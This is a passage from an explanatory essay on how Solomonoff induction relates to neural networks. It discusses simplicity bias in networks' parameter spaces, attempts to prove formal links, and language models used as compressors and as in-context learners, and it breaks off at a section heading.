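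The generator also produced mathematical sequences that the fixed prior almost never produces. A sample of 164 million programs from the fixed prior included 1,526 that printed arithmetic sequences such as 1, 3, 5, 7, but none that printed Fibonacci, geometric, quadratic or cubic sequences. The generator, which wrote about a thousand new programs a round, had produced all four of the missing types by round 512. This resembles Solomonoff's idea of using earlier problems to shorten later searches, except that the generator learns which programs are worth running rather than which ones solve a given problem.

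With larger networks and more training, the loss on real data fell smoothly towards a floor. For text, ten times as much computation removed about a quarter of the loss above the floor, compared with about 10 to 20 per cent in published results for networks that train directly on text. On C code and formal mathematics, self-play improved more slowly than direct training. These rates don't measure the height of the floor, which is much higher for a network that has not trained on English.

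Cowsik and colleagues explain the results by distinguishing universal structure, such as copying and nesting, from contingent facts about a particular world. Self-play can supply only universal structure. They suggest that learning this structure may account for an important part of what networks gain from real data. The similar rates of improvement fit this explanation but don't establish it, because its formula assumes that each kind of information reduces the loss separately.

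Besides the fixed prior, the team compared self-play with training on strings from random grammars. The networks trained on grammars did better on text and code, where nested structure is especially useful, but worse on images, music and speech. The team used the loss on real text and DNA to tune settings such as the learning rate, but never to update the networks' parameters. All the networks had fewer than 25 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards.

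Self-play also reduced the amount of real data needed in later training. A network that began with self-play needed 320 million bytes of audio to finish training, compared with 496 million for one that started from random parameters. For images, the figures were 421 million and 588 million bytes. These figures exclude self-play itself, and most of the gap in loss had closed by the end of training.

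*PRECOCIAL* (Gu, Payani and Ellis, 2026) uses a language model to improve a data-generating program by rewriting it repeatedly. It scores each version by how well a network does on real text or code after training on that version's output. Networks trained first on the resulting data need 9 to 33 per cent fewer training steps on the real task to match those trained first on hand-designed synthetic data. This method may be more practical than self-play, but it is a weaker test of Solomonoff's theory, because the language model has already learned from human writing and the programs are selected using real data.

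### What the random programs leave open

Even perfect training would only make these networks match a particular bounded mixture. For Grau-Moya's team, this is a mixture of BrainPhoque programs limited to 1,000 steps and 256 output symbols. Because that mixture is computable, Putnam's construction yields a sequence that it fails to predict. Only the limit that these mixtures approach as their bounds rise is universal.

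The training data cover even this bounded target thinly. A particular program of ten instructions comes up about once in 282 million samples, so it would probably not appear among the 64 million training sequences. Each additional instruction makes a particular program seven times rarer, much as each extra bit of program length doubles the time Levin's search takes. Shorter or equivalent programs may print the same output, but a pattern that only long programs produce will almost never appear in training.

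The choice of machine also matters a great deal in practice. Feeding a universal machine suitably biased random bits is equivalent to feeding fair random bits to a different machine, so training a generator of such bits is roughly a search for a better machine. In theory, changing the machine changes the prior by at most a constant factor, but in Cowsik's experiment, whether a small network learned anything useful about text depended on that choice.

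Ebtekar and colleagues raise a more basic problem. By the No Free Lunch argument, a network can fit every training sequence and still make any prediction on a sequence it hasn't seen, even if the training sequences come from Solomonoff's own prior. The log-loss argument doesn't rule this out, because it determines the best prediction only for openings that occur in the data. Good results on new inputs therefore "cannot be solely attributed to their synthetic data", and the networks must have had some useful bias before training.

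Grau-Moya's results support this. The transformers and LSTMs trained on the same kind of data with the same loss, but the transformers transferred more to the algorithmic tasks and the LSTMs more to the tree sequences. The LSTMs also kept predicting far better than the transformers past symbol 256, where neither had been trained. These differences must come from the networks' designs and how training adjusts their parameters, not from the random programs.

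## Ordinary neural networks and their preference for simple functions

Most neural networks are trained on photographs, text or measurements rather than the output of random programs, but they too must favour some rules over others that fit the data equally well. Training adjusts a network's parameters, the numbers that set how strongly its artificial neurons affect one another. The usual method, stochastic gradient descent, takes a small batch of examples, calculates which slight change to the parameters would reduce the error on those examples fastest, makes that change, and repeats.

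Modern networks often have far more parameters than training examples. Larger networks usually do better on new cases, although classical statistics predicts that a model this flexible will fit the noise in its training data and then fail on new cases. The statistician Leo Breiman asked in 1995 why heavily overparameterised networks don't overfit, and researchers still disagree about the answer.

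In 2017, Zhang and colleagues made the puzzle clearer by training networks on a standard collection of small photographs with random labels. The networks memorised the random labels, and this didn't take much longer than learning the correct ones. So the networks can represent useless rules, and training can find them. Yet when the labels are correct, the same network finds a rule that works on new photographs. A fixed measure of the network's flexibility can't explain the difference, because it is the same in both cases.

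In *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018) proposed an explanation that depends very little on the training method. Each setting of the parameters makes the network compute some function. If vastly more settings produce simple functions than complicated ones, almost any method that fits the data will tend to find a simple function. They noted that networks also generalise well under other training methods, including some that don't use gradients, and that replacing stochastic gradient descent with plain gradient descent changes the results by at most a few percentage points.

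### Drawing networks at random

Valle Pérez and colleagues tested the idea on small functions that take seven inputs, each 0 or 1, and return a 0 or a 1. There are 128 possible combinations of inputs, so each function is a list of 128 answers, and there are 2¹²⁸ functions, or about 3 × 10³⁸. A network with two layers of 40 neurons can compute almost all of them.

The team drew up to ten billion random parameter settings and counted how often each function appeared. The frequencies closely followed Zipf's law, in which the nth most common item is 1/n as common as the first. The fitted curve gives the most common function a probability of about 1 per cent, and the probabilities along it span some 39 orders of magnitude. If all functions were equally likely, almost certainly none would have appeared twice.

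The common functions were all simple. The team measured complexity with a method based on Lempel–Ziv compression, which is also the basis of zip files. The score counts the new patterns that appear in the list of 128 answers, going from left to right, so a repetitive list gets a low score. The highest probability of any function at a given score fell roughly exponentially as the score rose.

A general result by Dingle, Camargo and Louis had led the team to expect this. If a simple procedure turns random inputs into outputs, the probability of an output x is at most

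2^(−aK(x) + b),

where K(x) is an estimate of the output's complexity, and a and b depend on the procedure but not on x. The reason is a counting argument. At most a thousand outputs can have a probability of a thousandth or more, so anyone who knows the procedure can list them and pick one out with ten bits. A probable output therefore always has a short description. The same bound predicts which shapes RNA molecules fold into when their sequences are random.

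The experiment was necessary because the bound doesn't show that a network's probabilities are unequal. The bound is also only an upper limit, so some simple functions can still be rare.

### Weakening the preference

The 2018 experiment showed that random networks prefer simple functions, but some other property of networks might explain why trained ones generalise. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, tested whether the preference is responsible by varying its strength.

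They used networks with ten layers of 40 neurons on the same seven-input functions. They drew the starting weights from a bell curve and varied its width. At a width of 1, the preference for simple functions was about as strong as in standard networks. As the width increased to 8, the networks became chaotic, meaning that small differences between inputs grew from layer to layer, and the preference weakened.

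The team then chose a target function, trained each network until it gave the right answer on 64 of the 128 inputs, and tested it on the other 64. About 2 × 10¹⁹ functions fit any such training set, and a learner that picks one of them at random does no better than guessing. The networks with a width of 1 made far fewer errors than those with a width of 8 on simple targets, but both did badly on very complex ones. The more strongly biased networks usually settled on a function simpler than the target, while the others usually settled on one more complex than the target.

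Surprisingly, the weaker preference was still enormous. Mingard and colleagues estimate that at a width of 8, the simplest functions were about 10²⁵ times as probable as the average function. This wasn't enough because complicated functions are so numerous. The number of functions with a complexity of K bits grows roughly as 2^K. If each has a probability proportional to 2^(−K), as under the universal prior, the two effects cancel and every level of complexity gets about the same total probability. The team found a nearly flat distribution of this kind at a width of 1.

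Suppose instead that each function's probability is proportional to 2^(−0.8K). An individual simple function is still much more probable than an individual complex one, but the total probability at each complexity level now grows as 2^(0.2K). The functions with a complexity of 120 bits are then about a million times as probable in total as those with a complexity of 20 bits. So even if the preference for simplicity is only modestly weaker, the network can nearly always end up with a complicated function.

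Two further tests support this account. In the first, the team discarded every trained network whose function was more complex than a chosen limit. All the learners did best when the limit equalled the target's complexity. As the limit rose above that, the learner that picks at random made steadily more errors, but the networks with a width of 1 were hardly affected, since they seldom learned complicated functions anyway.

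The other test was to predict the outcome of training without training any networks. A function that is wrong on a fraction ε of inputs has a probability of about (1 − ε)^m of fitting m random examples. If it is wrong on a tenth of inputs, it has about a 35 per cent chance of fitting ten examples and a 4 per cent chance of fitting thirty. For each level of complexity, the team averaged this chance over the few most accurate functions at that level, then multiplied it by the probability that an untrained network has that complexity. These predictions closely matched the complexities of the functions that gradient descent found, for several targets and training set sizes. This is the best evidence that the preference itself mattered, because changing the width of the starting weights also changes how training proceeds, which alone might have caused the errors.

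The pattern was similar for handwritten digits and small colour photographs. Drawing the starting weights from a wider range and adding layers both produced more errors, and the advantage of the strongly biased networks shrank as the team replaced more of the digits' labels with random ones. The team could not calculate the chance of fitting the data for these networks. They also switched to a complexity measure that estimates how densely the boundaries between a network's categories are packed. This is close to measuring smoothness, so the image results can't distinguish a preference for short programs from a preference for smooth functions.

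Mingard and colleagues set out to explain only why large networks generalise at all, not why some generalise better than others. In a 2023 preprint, *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, they wrote that finding out whether the links to Solomonoff induction are "superficial or profound" would take much more work. In the published version, they call those links an interesting direction to explore.

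### Why simple functions take up more room

A network with three parameters, a, b and c, is enough to show where such a preference can come from. Its input x is 0 or 1. One hidden neuron calculates ax + b and outputs the result if it is positive, or 0 otherwise. The network returns 1 if c times the neuron's output is greater than 0, and 0 otherwise. If each parameter can be −1, 0 or 1, there are 27 settings.

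| Function | Settings that produce it |
|---|---|
| Always 0 | 23 |
| Always 1 | 2 |
| Same as the input | 1 |
| Opposite of the input | 1 |

If c is 0 or −1, the network returns 0 whatever a and b are, which accounts for 18 of the 23 settings in the first row. The network copies its input only when all three parameters have particular values. A function that constrains only a few parameters leaves the rest free to vary, and each free parameter multiplies the number of settings that produce the function.

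Short programs have the same advantage because they leave more bits free in a string of fixed length, as in Rathmanner and Hutter's derivation of the universal prior. Lucius Bushnaq, who researches the theory of neural networks, drew this parallel in a talk that he later discussed with two colleagues in *Deep Learning is cheap Solomonoff induction?*. In large networks, neurons that don't respond to any input and neurons that duplicate one another act like c in the small example, because changing the parameters around them doesn't change the function.

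The small network also shows a limit of the parallel, since what counts as simple depends on how the network is built. "Always 1" is as short as "always 0" in any ordinary programming language, yet it takes up less than a tenth as much of the parameter space.

Valle Pérez and colleagues used the share of parameter space to limit a network's errors. Let P be the probability that a random setting fits all m training examples. If training picks among the settings that fit in proportion to the space they fill, then with probability 1 − δ the expected error rate ε satisfies

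−ln(1 − ε) ≤ [ln(1/P) + ln(2m/δ)] / (m − 1).

Suppose there are 10,000 examples with two possible labels and a 5 per cent chance of failure. If every labelling were equally likely, P would be 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ and the limit on the error rate would be 50 per cent, no better than guessing. If the network's preference raises P to 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, which is still tiny, the limit falls to about 7 per cent.

### Three attempts to make the link exact

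So far the comparison with Solomonoff's mixture is only an analogy. Bushnaq (2025), in *From SLT to AIT*, turned part of it into a theorem. Suppose a learner starts with equal weight on every setting in some region of parameter space, updates the weights by Bayes' rule, and predicts with the weighted average. Pick any single setting w. Let 2^(−C) be the share of the region filled by settings whose predictions agree with w's to within ε bits on every possible input. Then after N predictions,

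expected loss of the average ≤ expected loss of w + C + Nε.

The proof repeats the dominance argument, with a volume in place of a program's weight. If C is 1,000 bits, ε is a thousandth of a bit and N is 100,000, the average's total loss is at most 1,100 bits more than w's, or about a hundredth of a bit per prediction.

Most theorems about how networks generalise assume that new data come from the same source as the training data. This one doesn't, so it also covers a network that learns to classify animals from outdoor photographs and is then given indoor ones. This generality requires the settings that count towards the volume to agree with w on every possible input, which makes C larger than if they only had to agree on average. The theorem also assumes a learner that averages over all settings, whereas gradient descent ends with just one.

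Bushnaq then asks whether such a network predicts as well as a mixture of programs with limited time and memory, to within a constant. If each could match the other, replacing programs with networks would be much like changing the programming language. He guesses that the mixture of programs can match the network, because a program can simulate any network. He thinks the reverse is probably false for networks in general, because his definition is broad enough to include a family of polynomials. He had expected the reverse to hold for designs that can imitate a universal machine within limits, such as language models that write out intermediate steps, but this was harder to prove than he thought.

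Troiani and Murfet (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals*, proved that Solomonoff's mixture can match any computable Bayesian model, up to a constant. Their proof constructs one program that imitates the model using coin flips. The program chooses a large cell of parameter space at random, then repeatedly narrows it as it prints data, fast enough that the error at step t is at most 1/t². These errors add up to at most π²/6, so the probability the program gives to any data is within a factor of about 5.2 of the model's. By dominance, the total loss of Solomonoff's mixture exceeds the program's by at most a constant.

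If the data are independent draws from one source and some technical conditions hold, the mixture's total loss is at most

loss of the best setting + λ log₂ n,

plus smaller terms, where n is the number of observations and λ is the model's learning coefficient. When every parameter matters separately, λ is half the number of parameters. When the model can vary its parameters without changing its predictions, λ is smaller. For a model with 100 parameters and a million observations, the second term is about 1,000 bits if λ is 50, but only 200 bits if λ is 10.

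The theorem requires that the model's parameters stay within a bounded region and that its probabilities be computable, change smoothly, and never fall below some positive minimum. It shows that Solomonoff's mixture does nearly as well as the model. The mixture includes every computable source, so this result is not very surprising, as Troiani and Murfet say. The descriptive claim needs the converse, that a network does nearly as well as Solomonoff's mixture, and the theorem doesn't show that.

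People training a neural network often shrink all its weights slightly at each step, a practice known as weight decay, which usually improves the network's performance on new data. *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (Musat, 2026) proves a relationship, holding in both directions, between a function's Kolmogorov complexity and the smallest total weight with which a network can compute it. For a function of complexity K, this total approaches K/log₂ K as K grows, measured in units of the smallest weight allowed.

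For a complexity of a million bits, the formula gives about 50,000 non-zero weights. Each weight has only a few possible values, so most of the information is in the positions of the non-zero weights. Specifying one position out of a million takes about 20 bits.

With a suitable amount of weight decay, the best possible outcome of ordinary training compresses the data about as well as MDL applied to programs. That would make training a form of MDL rather than a mixture. The proof assumes that the network stores its weights with fixed precision and applies the same layers repeatedly with unlimited memory, which makes it a universal machine. Most current networks don't work this way. The theorem also covers only the best possible outcome, which gradient descent may not reach.

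Musat also examined whether random weights would reproduce the universal prior in these networks, and his partial results were negative. He considered networks that grow without limit, with each weight drawn independently. If the expected number of non-zero weights also grows without limit, networks with small total weight almost never appear. If it stays finite, almost every network prints nothing. Making a function's probability fall exponentially with its smallest total weight also fails, because the number of functions grows as 2^K while the penalty's exponent grows only as K/log₂ K, so the probabilities would add up to infinity. These results make the findings of Mingard and colleagues harder to extend to universal machines, but they don't contradict those experiments, which used networks that have a fixed size and run once per input.

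### Do trained networks contain programs?

*Deep learning as program synthesis* (Furman, 2026) uses a different kind of evidence, from inside trained networks, to argue that deep learning works because it searches in some efficient way for simple programs that explain the data. Furman doesn't claim to have originated the idea, which is common among researchers at leading AI companies.

The clearest example is a small network trained to add two numbers and give the remainder on division by 113. The network first memorises the training set, about 30 per cent of the possible pairs, and does no better than chance on the rest. If training continues with weight decay, its accuracy on the other pairs suddenly jumps to nearly 100 per cent. Researchers who examined the weights found that the network had learned to place the numbers around a circle and add them by adding angles, using trigonometric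 identities. Weight decay caused the change in this case, rather than a better fit to the training pairs, which the network had already memorised.

In a much larger network that classifies photographs, researchers traced how a detector for cars combines the outputs of detectors for wheels, windows and car bodies. The network reuses its simplest detectors, such as those for edges, for many categories. Furman considers something a program if it builds a complicated operation out of small reusable parts. He concedes that such clear examples are rare and could be exceptions, but argues that someone who probed the individual transistors of a games console would also fail to find the program it was running.

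Several readers challenged the essay in its comments. One, who had trained in program synthesis, found little in it beyond the familiar point that learning programs is a generalised form of curve fitting. Furman replied that this reader had reversed the claim, and that while everyone agrees programs are functions, it would be surprising if a method that seems only to fit curves turned out to prefer simple programs.

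Another commenter, Artemy, objected to the word "program". In Solomonoff's theory, any string that a universal machine can run is a program, so a network with its weights is already a program, and all networks of the same design have the same length. Generalization to new data depends on whether the function is simple. A table of answers and the method of angles give identical results if they compute the same function. Furman replied that two networks can compute the same function and still change differently under further training, because gradient descent depends on the parameters as well as the function.

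That reply requires a notion of program somewhere between the network's parameters and the function it computes, which nobody has yet defined. Programs are discrete, but a network's parameters can change gradually from running one program to running another, with no obvious point where the first becomes the second. Furman names this as one of two unsolved problems. The other is how gradient descent could find good programs quickly when every known general search method takes exponential time.

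### Parity and what training can find

Gradient descent has great trouble learning parity, even though a short program can compute it. A parity function returns 1 if an odd number of the bits in a chosen subset of its input are 1. There are about 17 trillion ways to choose ten bits from a hundred, so a program needs only about 44 bits to record the subset, plus a short routine to count the 1s in it. The function is also easy to infer from data. Each example gives one linear equation, in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0, and a little over a hundred random examples are usually enough to find the subset by Gaussian elimination.

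A method that improves a guess little by little gets almost no help from the data, because a partly correct guess matches the data no better than an entirely wrong one. A guess that includes nine of the ten chosen bits and omits the last agrees with the true function on exactly half of all inputs, as does a guess that includes none of them.

According to a commenter on Furman's essay, simple networks can learn parity, but their training time grows roughly as n^k when the function depends on k of n bits. For a hundred bits, that is about a million steps if k is 3 and 10²⁰ if k is 10. The time needed to try every possible choice of k bits grows in much the same way. The first gradients contain a weak signal of the answer, but it shrinks exponentially as k increases. The same commenter recalled an experiment in which a network had to give the parity of the answers to k simple questions about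 images. Learning stalled at about four questions, but reached about twenty when the network was also given the answers to the individual questions during training.

Gradient descent also has trouble learning ciphers. Furman points out that a network's weights could contain a pseudorandom generator, so a learner that averaged over all possible weights would give that generator some probability and soon discover it. Gradient descent would have to break the cipher to find it.

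Dmitry, one of the two colleagues in the discussion with Bushnaq, concludes that what training can find matters more than how much of parameter space a solution fills. Training repeatedly looks for a slightly better solution near the network's current one, so a network can learn a method only if a chain of such improvements leads to it from an ordinary starting point. What the network learns first can therefore affect what it can learn later, which never happens to an ideal Bayesian learner. Dmitry adds that a network that already understood language and logic might solve parity by reasoning about it, though less directly than the shortest program would. Bushnaq agrees and describes the talk as a deliberately simplified story.

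This weakens the argument from parameter space but doesn't refute it. Valle Pérez and colleagues stated that their guarantee assumes gradient descent samples nearly uniformly from the parameter settings that fit the data. A later study, which Mingard and colleagues cite, compared trained networks with random ones that fit the same data and found that, to a first approximation, they computed the same functions with the same frequencies. But such comparisons are possible only where training succeeds, and for parity, training may not reach a good solution in any reasonable time, even though one exists.

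### Simple according to which machine?

Even a network that did sample its parameters at random would face Sterkenburg's objection that every computable predictor approximates Solomonoff's on some universal machine. This includes the networks with a width of 8, which generalised badly. A designer can build a universal machine that favours one of these networks, and the resulting mixture will predict almost exactly as the network does until the data provide strong evidence against it. If networks that generalise well and networks that generalise badly both approximate Solomonoff induction, the approximation doesn't explain why some generalise well.

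The word "simple" raises the same difficulty. Measuring simplicity by a network's own prior guarantees the finding that the network prefers simple functions. One of Furman's commenters made a similar point and thought Ebtekar's work might offer a way to avoid the problem.

The experiments on seven-input functions avoid this problem because they measured complexity by data compression, independently of the network. The networks could have shown no preference for functions that were simple by this measure, and the weakly biased ones did generalise worse. However, the experiments tested only Lempel–Ziv complexity on lists of 128 bits. A translator between two ordinary programming languages is usually longer than that, so the invariance theorem can't establish that one of these functions has a shorter program than another on every reasonable machine.

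Valle Pérez and colleagues found that a function's probability also rises as its smallest logical formula gets shorter and as its answer becomes less sensitive to changes in the input, so the experiments don't single out program length as what networks prefer. These measures usually agree, but they disagree completely on parity, which has a very short program even though changing any one of the chosen bits always changes the answer. Networks' trouble with parity fits a preference for insensitive functions better than a preference for short programs.

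Artemy raised another difficulty. The type of network and the addition of altered copies of the training images both affect how well networks generalise, but they would make little difference if a general preference for simplicity were all that mattered. Like the choice of programming language, such details may matter most when data are scarce. Mingard and colleagues likewise expect that much of the recent progress in large models such as GPT-4 comes from biases that training adds to a network's initial preference for simplicity.

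## Language models as compressors

Basic training lowers a language model's log loss on text. Log loss is also the size, in bits, of the text after compression with the model. Researchers can therefore use a language model as a zip program and measure how much it shrinks different kinds of data.

### How a prediction becomes a code

Suppose a language model is given the text "th" and assigns the next letter a probability of 1/2 for e, 1/4 for a, and 1/8 each for i and o. To send that letter in as few bits as possible, a sender can use the codes 0, 10, 110 and 111. A letter with probability 1/8 then takes 3 bits and one with probability 1/2 takes 1 bit, which equals the model's log loss in each case. If the probabilities are right, the average length is 1.75 bits, compared with 2 bits for a code that uses the same length for all four letters. The receiver runs the same model on the text so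 far, gets the same table of codes, and looks up the letter.

Few real probabilities are powers of one half, so a code that uses a whole number of bits for each letter usually wastes space. Arithmetic coding, which dates from the 1970s, avoids this by turning the whole message into one number between 0 and 1. The first letter selects an interval within that range as wide as the letter's probability, and each later letter selects a part of the previous interval in the same way. If a model gives each of ten letters a probability of 0.9, the final interval is 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35, wide, and three bits are enough to specify a number inside it. Separate codes for the ten letters would need at least ten bits. The encoded message is at most about two bits longer than the model's total log loss.

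A compressor can also be turned into a predictor. If adding an e to a text makes its compressed file one bit longer and adding an o makes it three bits longer, the compressor in effect treats e as four times as likely as o. In *Language Modeling Is Compression*, Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023) used the ordinary compression program gzip to generate English this way and got gibberish. They also point out that an ideal compressor that shrank every string to its Kolmogorov complexity would give Solomonoff's predictor.

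### A text model on pictures and speech

Delétang's team, mostly at Google DeepMind, compressed a gigabyte each of Wikipedia text, greyscale fragments of photographs, and recorded speech. They used Meta's Llama 2, DeepMind's Chinchilla, and small transformers they had trained on Wikipedia. They converted the brightness of each pixel into a character so that the text models could process the photographs. They split the data into pieces of 2,048 bytes and compressed each piece independently.

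The table gives compressed sizes as percentages of the original. PNG and FLAC are standard lossless formats for images and audio, while gzip and LZMA2 are general-purpose compressors. The last column adds the model's size to the compressed size.

| Compressor | Text | Pictures | Speech | Text, including the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gzip | 32.3 | 70.7 | 36.4 | 32.3 |
| LZMA2 | 23.0 | 57.9 | 29.9 | 23.0 |
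| PNG | 42.9 | 58.5 | 32.2 | 42.9 |
| FLAC | 89.5 | 61.9 | 30.9 | 89.5 |
| Small transformer (3.2 million parameters) | 17.0 | 215.8 | 228.2 | 17.7 |
| Llama 2 (7 billion) | 8.9 | 53.4 | 23.1 | 1,408.9 |
| Chinchilla (70 billion) | 8.3 | 48.0 | 21.0 | 14,008.3 |

The paper's abstract reports even better figures for Chinchilla, 43.4 per cent for pictures and 16.4 per cent for speech. On either set of figures, a model trained on web pages, books and code did better than formats designed for pictures and sound. The model's weights stayed fixed, so it had to learn the statistics of each fragment from the fragment itself, and its compression improved as it processed more of the fragment. The small transformers, trained only on Wikipedia, roughly doubled the size of the pictures. No lossless compressor can shrink every input, and Chinchilla's output for random bytes was slightly larger than the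 original.

A mixture over many kinds of source would adapt in this way, but so would a predictor that had only learned to look for repetition and gradual change, which are common in images and sound. The test may also favor the language models a little, because PNG and FLAC were run on small greyscale image patches and speech reduced to eight bits per sample.

### Whether a huge network can be simple

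Chinchilla's 70 billion parameters take up 140 gigabytes at two bytes each, so a sender who had to include them would send 140 gigabytes of parameters to transmit one gigabyte of text. Compressing the parameters hardly helps, since gzip reduced the size of a smaller transformer by less than 8 per cent.

With enough data, a large model saves more space through better compression than its parameters take up. If the rates in the table held for larger files, Llama 2 would overtake LZMA2 at about 100 gigabytes of text and Chinchilla would do so at about a terabyte. Chinchilla would overtake Llama 2 only at about 21 terabytes. Delétang and colleagues found the same pattern in their small transformers. For each amount of data there was a best model size, beyond which the extra parameters added more bytes than they saved. These totals include the size of the parameters, as MDL requires, and by that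 measure every large language model is a very long program.

The other way of counting includes the training code but not the parameters. Sender and receiver start with the same untrained network, which a short script can generate from a random seed. The sender encodes the first batch of text using the untrained network's predictions. After the receiver decodes it, both train their copies of the network on that batch and use the slightly improved networks for the second. The total is the length of the script plus the loss on each batch, measured before the network trains on it.

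Suppose, with invented numbers, that a network with 10 billion parameters reads 100 billion characters. Its loss averages 0.9 bits per character during training and ends at 0.8. Storing the finished network takes 20 gigabytes, and encoding the text with it takes another 10. With the second method, the text takes 11.25 gigabytes and the training script almost nothing. Only 1.25 of those gigabytes are for what the network learned, which is the total amount by which its loss during training exceeded its final loss. (Finzi and colleagues use the same excess as their quick estimate of epiplexity.) Using a network with ten times as many parameters changes one number in the script, and the total goes down if the larger network learns faster. Delétang and colleagues cite a 2018 finding by Léonard Blier and Yann Ollivier that this method compresses better when networks have more parameters than they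 need. Delétang and colleagues didn't use the method themselves because the sender and receiver both have to do all the training, which takes a lot of computation for large models.

This choice greatly affects the comparison with Solomonoff. His mixture includes the training script among its programs, so its regret against a network that learns as it goes is at most the script's length, perhaps a million bits. Against a finished copy of Chinchilla, the obvious limit is the length of its parameters, about 1.1 trillion bits. A huge network can therefore be simple in the sense that a short program produces it from the data. But Chinchilla did not train on the speech recordings, so a receiver with the script would also need Chinchilla's training text to rebuild it. Ebtekar and colleagues would put the training data or the parameters in the learner's store of background information, so that a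 description needs only their address.

A short description of this kind doesn't show that training favours short programs, because the script would be just as short if the network learned badly.

### Compression and test scores

Some researchers hold that compressing well and being intelligent are the same thing, and since 2006 Hutter has offered a prize for compressing Wikipedia. In *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested whether compression and intelligence are at least correlated. They took 31 public language models from many organisations and 12 benchmarks of knowledge, programming and mathematics. For each subject they collected roughly 100 million characters of matching text, such as Python code for programming. They chose recent text so that the models were unlikely to have trained on it, then measured how many bits per character each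 model needed to compress it.

Models that needed fewer bits per character had higher average scores. The correlation was −0.93 overall and about −0.95 within each subject, where −1 would be an exact straight line. A model's average score was typically about three percentage points off the line, little more than the difference that rewording the questions can make. The pattern held across models with different designs and training data.

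The correlation that Huang and colleagues found between compression and test scores weakened considerably when the text didn't match the test, such as when they compared general knowledge scores with compression of code. For mathematics problems that the models solved by writing programs, compression of a mix of code and mathematics papers predicted scores better than compression of either alone. So how well a model compresses one kind of text doesn't measure its general ability. The team also left three Qwen models out of the mathematics results because their training data probably included some of the test questions. They studied only base models, which have had no further training to follow instructions, because that training stops a model from being a general-purpose compressor. Their result therefore doesn't directly cover the assistants and agents that people use now.

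*Is Compression Really Linear with Code Intelligence?* (2025) repeated the comparison for programming with more languages and task types, and gave the models a little extra training so that differences in answer format mattered less. It found a logarithmic relationship rather than a linear one. Both results could be right, since Huang's team included only well-trained models, which may cover a stretch of the logarithmic curve short enough to look straight.

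Two predictors can also be right equally often but have very different log losses. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* reports a small experiment in which several predictors were given the first 16 bits of a sequence and had to continue it for another 64. The experiment used 48 sequences from a list of 11,250 simple rules. Context tree weighting, the method in Veness's agent, had a log loss of 0.81 on the next bit, while a tiny transformer trained only on the 16 bits had 6.89. Both guessed right about 54 per cent of the time. The transformer was much more confident when it was wrong, and log loss penalizes confident errors heavily.

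Predictors that could consult the list of rules did better. Among the rules that fitted, giving more weight to those with shorter programs gave 65 per cent accuracy, and weighting them all equally gave 75 per cent. The preference for short programs lowered accuracy here, though the team had picked equal numbers of sequences from four families of rules rather than favouring simple rules.

### Learning from a prompt

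Chinchilla's results on pictures depended on in-context learning, in which a model picks up a pattern from its prompt without any change to its parameters. Given a prompt that lists 4 → 4, 8 → 8 and 11 → 11 and ends with "0 →", a language model has to choose between the identity and the cubic. Sang Michael Xie and colleagues proposed in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (2022) that models handle such prompts as a Bayesian would. The log-loss argument for mixtures makes this plausible, because the examples in a prompt are evidence about which kind of source produced the text.

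Later theory supports the idea in simplified settings. Wakayama and Suzuki (2025), in *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference*, argue that a model's performance on a new prompt is limited by the uncertainty a Bayesian would still have about the task, not just by the quality of its training. They also cite studies in which simplified transformers carried out standard statistical methods, such as least squares, within a prompt, sometimes almost as well as the best possible Bayesian predictor.

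In *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction*, Wan and Mei (2025) compress a text with a language model and combine the compressed text with a count of decoding steps and a random seed. The result is a program that a machine containing the model can run to print the text and then continue it. Better predictions make the program shorter, so it gets more weight in the universal prior. Wan and Mei add up the weights over all possible seeds, first for the text and then for the text with one more token (a word or part of a word). Dividing the second total by the first gives the model's own probability for that token, times a factor that is the same for every token.

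The derivation only recovers what it assumed. None of its steps requires the model to predict well, so they work equally well for Laplace's rule or for a predictor that always gives fifty-fifty odds. Wan and Mei build the model's parameters into the universal machine, so the parameters don't count towards the package's length. For a model the size of Chinchilla, the machine would need more than a trillion bits of built-in instructions. This illustrates Sterkenburg's objection that any working predictor approximates Solomonoff's on a machine designed around it. Wan and Mei also report that prompts work better when the model assigns lower probability to the correct answers in the examples, especially for small models. This may be useful advice, but the theory doesn't explain it because the theory fits every predictor.

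### When order should not matter

Bayesian averaging has a consequence that experimenters can test. If the order of the data doesn't matter, as with coin tosses, then giving a model data sampled from its own predictions shouldn't change its later predictions on average. Laplace's rule passes this test. After three heads in four tosses, it gives the next toss a 2/3 chance of heads. Suppose we sample that toss from the rule's prediction instead of observing it, then predict the one after. A sampled head, which has a probability of 2/3, raises the estimate to 5/7, and a sampled tail lowers it to 4/7. The weighted average is still 2/3.

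Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, applied this test to models including Llama 2, Mistral, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, using three artificial problems with known sources. The models' predictions held steady over short stretches of imagined data but drifted over longer ones. Their uncertainty also did not shrink with more data at the rate Bayes' rule requires. Falck and colleagues conclude that in-context learning is not Bayesian. For example, they warn against using a language model halfway through a clinical trial to fill in results for the remaining patients, because its forecast could depend on which patient it filled in first.

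The failure is weaker evidence against Solomonoff's theory than it seems, because the test assumes that the learner has ruled out any pattern in the order of the data, and Solomonoff's mixture never does. The toy machine with three programs gives 010101 more than seventeen times the probability of 001011, although both strings contain three ones. Order also matters in books and code, so a model trained mostly on them should be sensitive to it. This does not justify overlooking evidence because it sits in the middle of a long prompt, an effect that *Predictable Compression Failures* (2025) lists among earlier findings.

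*LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization* (Chlon, Khamis and colleagues, 2025) measures how much these order effects add to a model's average loss. Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 90 per cent when the examples come in one order and 60 per cent in the other. Its average loss over the two orders is 0.44 bits. Averaging the two predictions first gives 75 per cent and a loss of 0.42 bits, so even this large disagreement adds only about 0.03 bits. Chlon's team traced the effect to positional encoding, which marks each token's position in a transformer's input. They argue that order effects add a measurable loss but do not refute the Bayesian account. The weakness of this defence, acknowledged in the paper's title, is that a model can be close to Bayesian on average and far from it on a particular prompt. Li and Teng's theorem also allows very large errors on rare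 sources even when the average loss is small.

### Twenty-six models against a mixture

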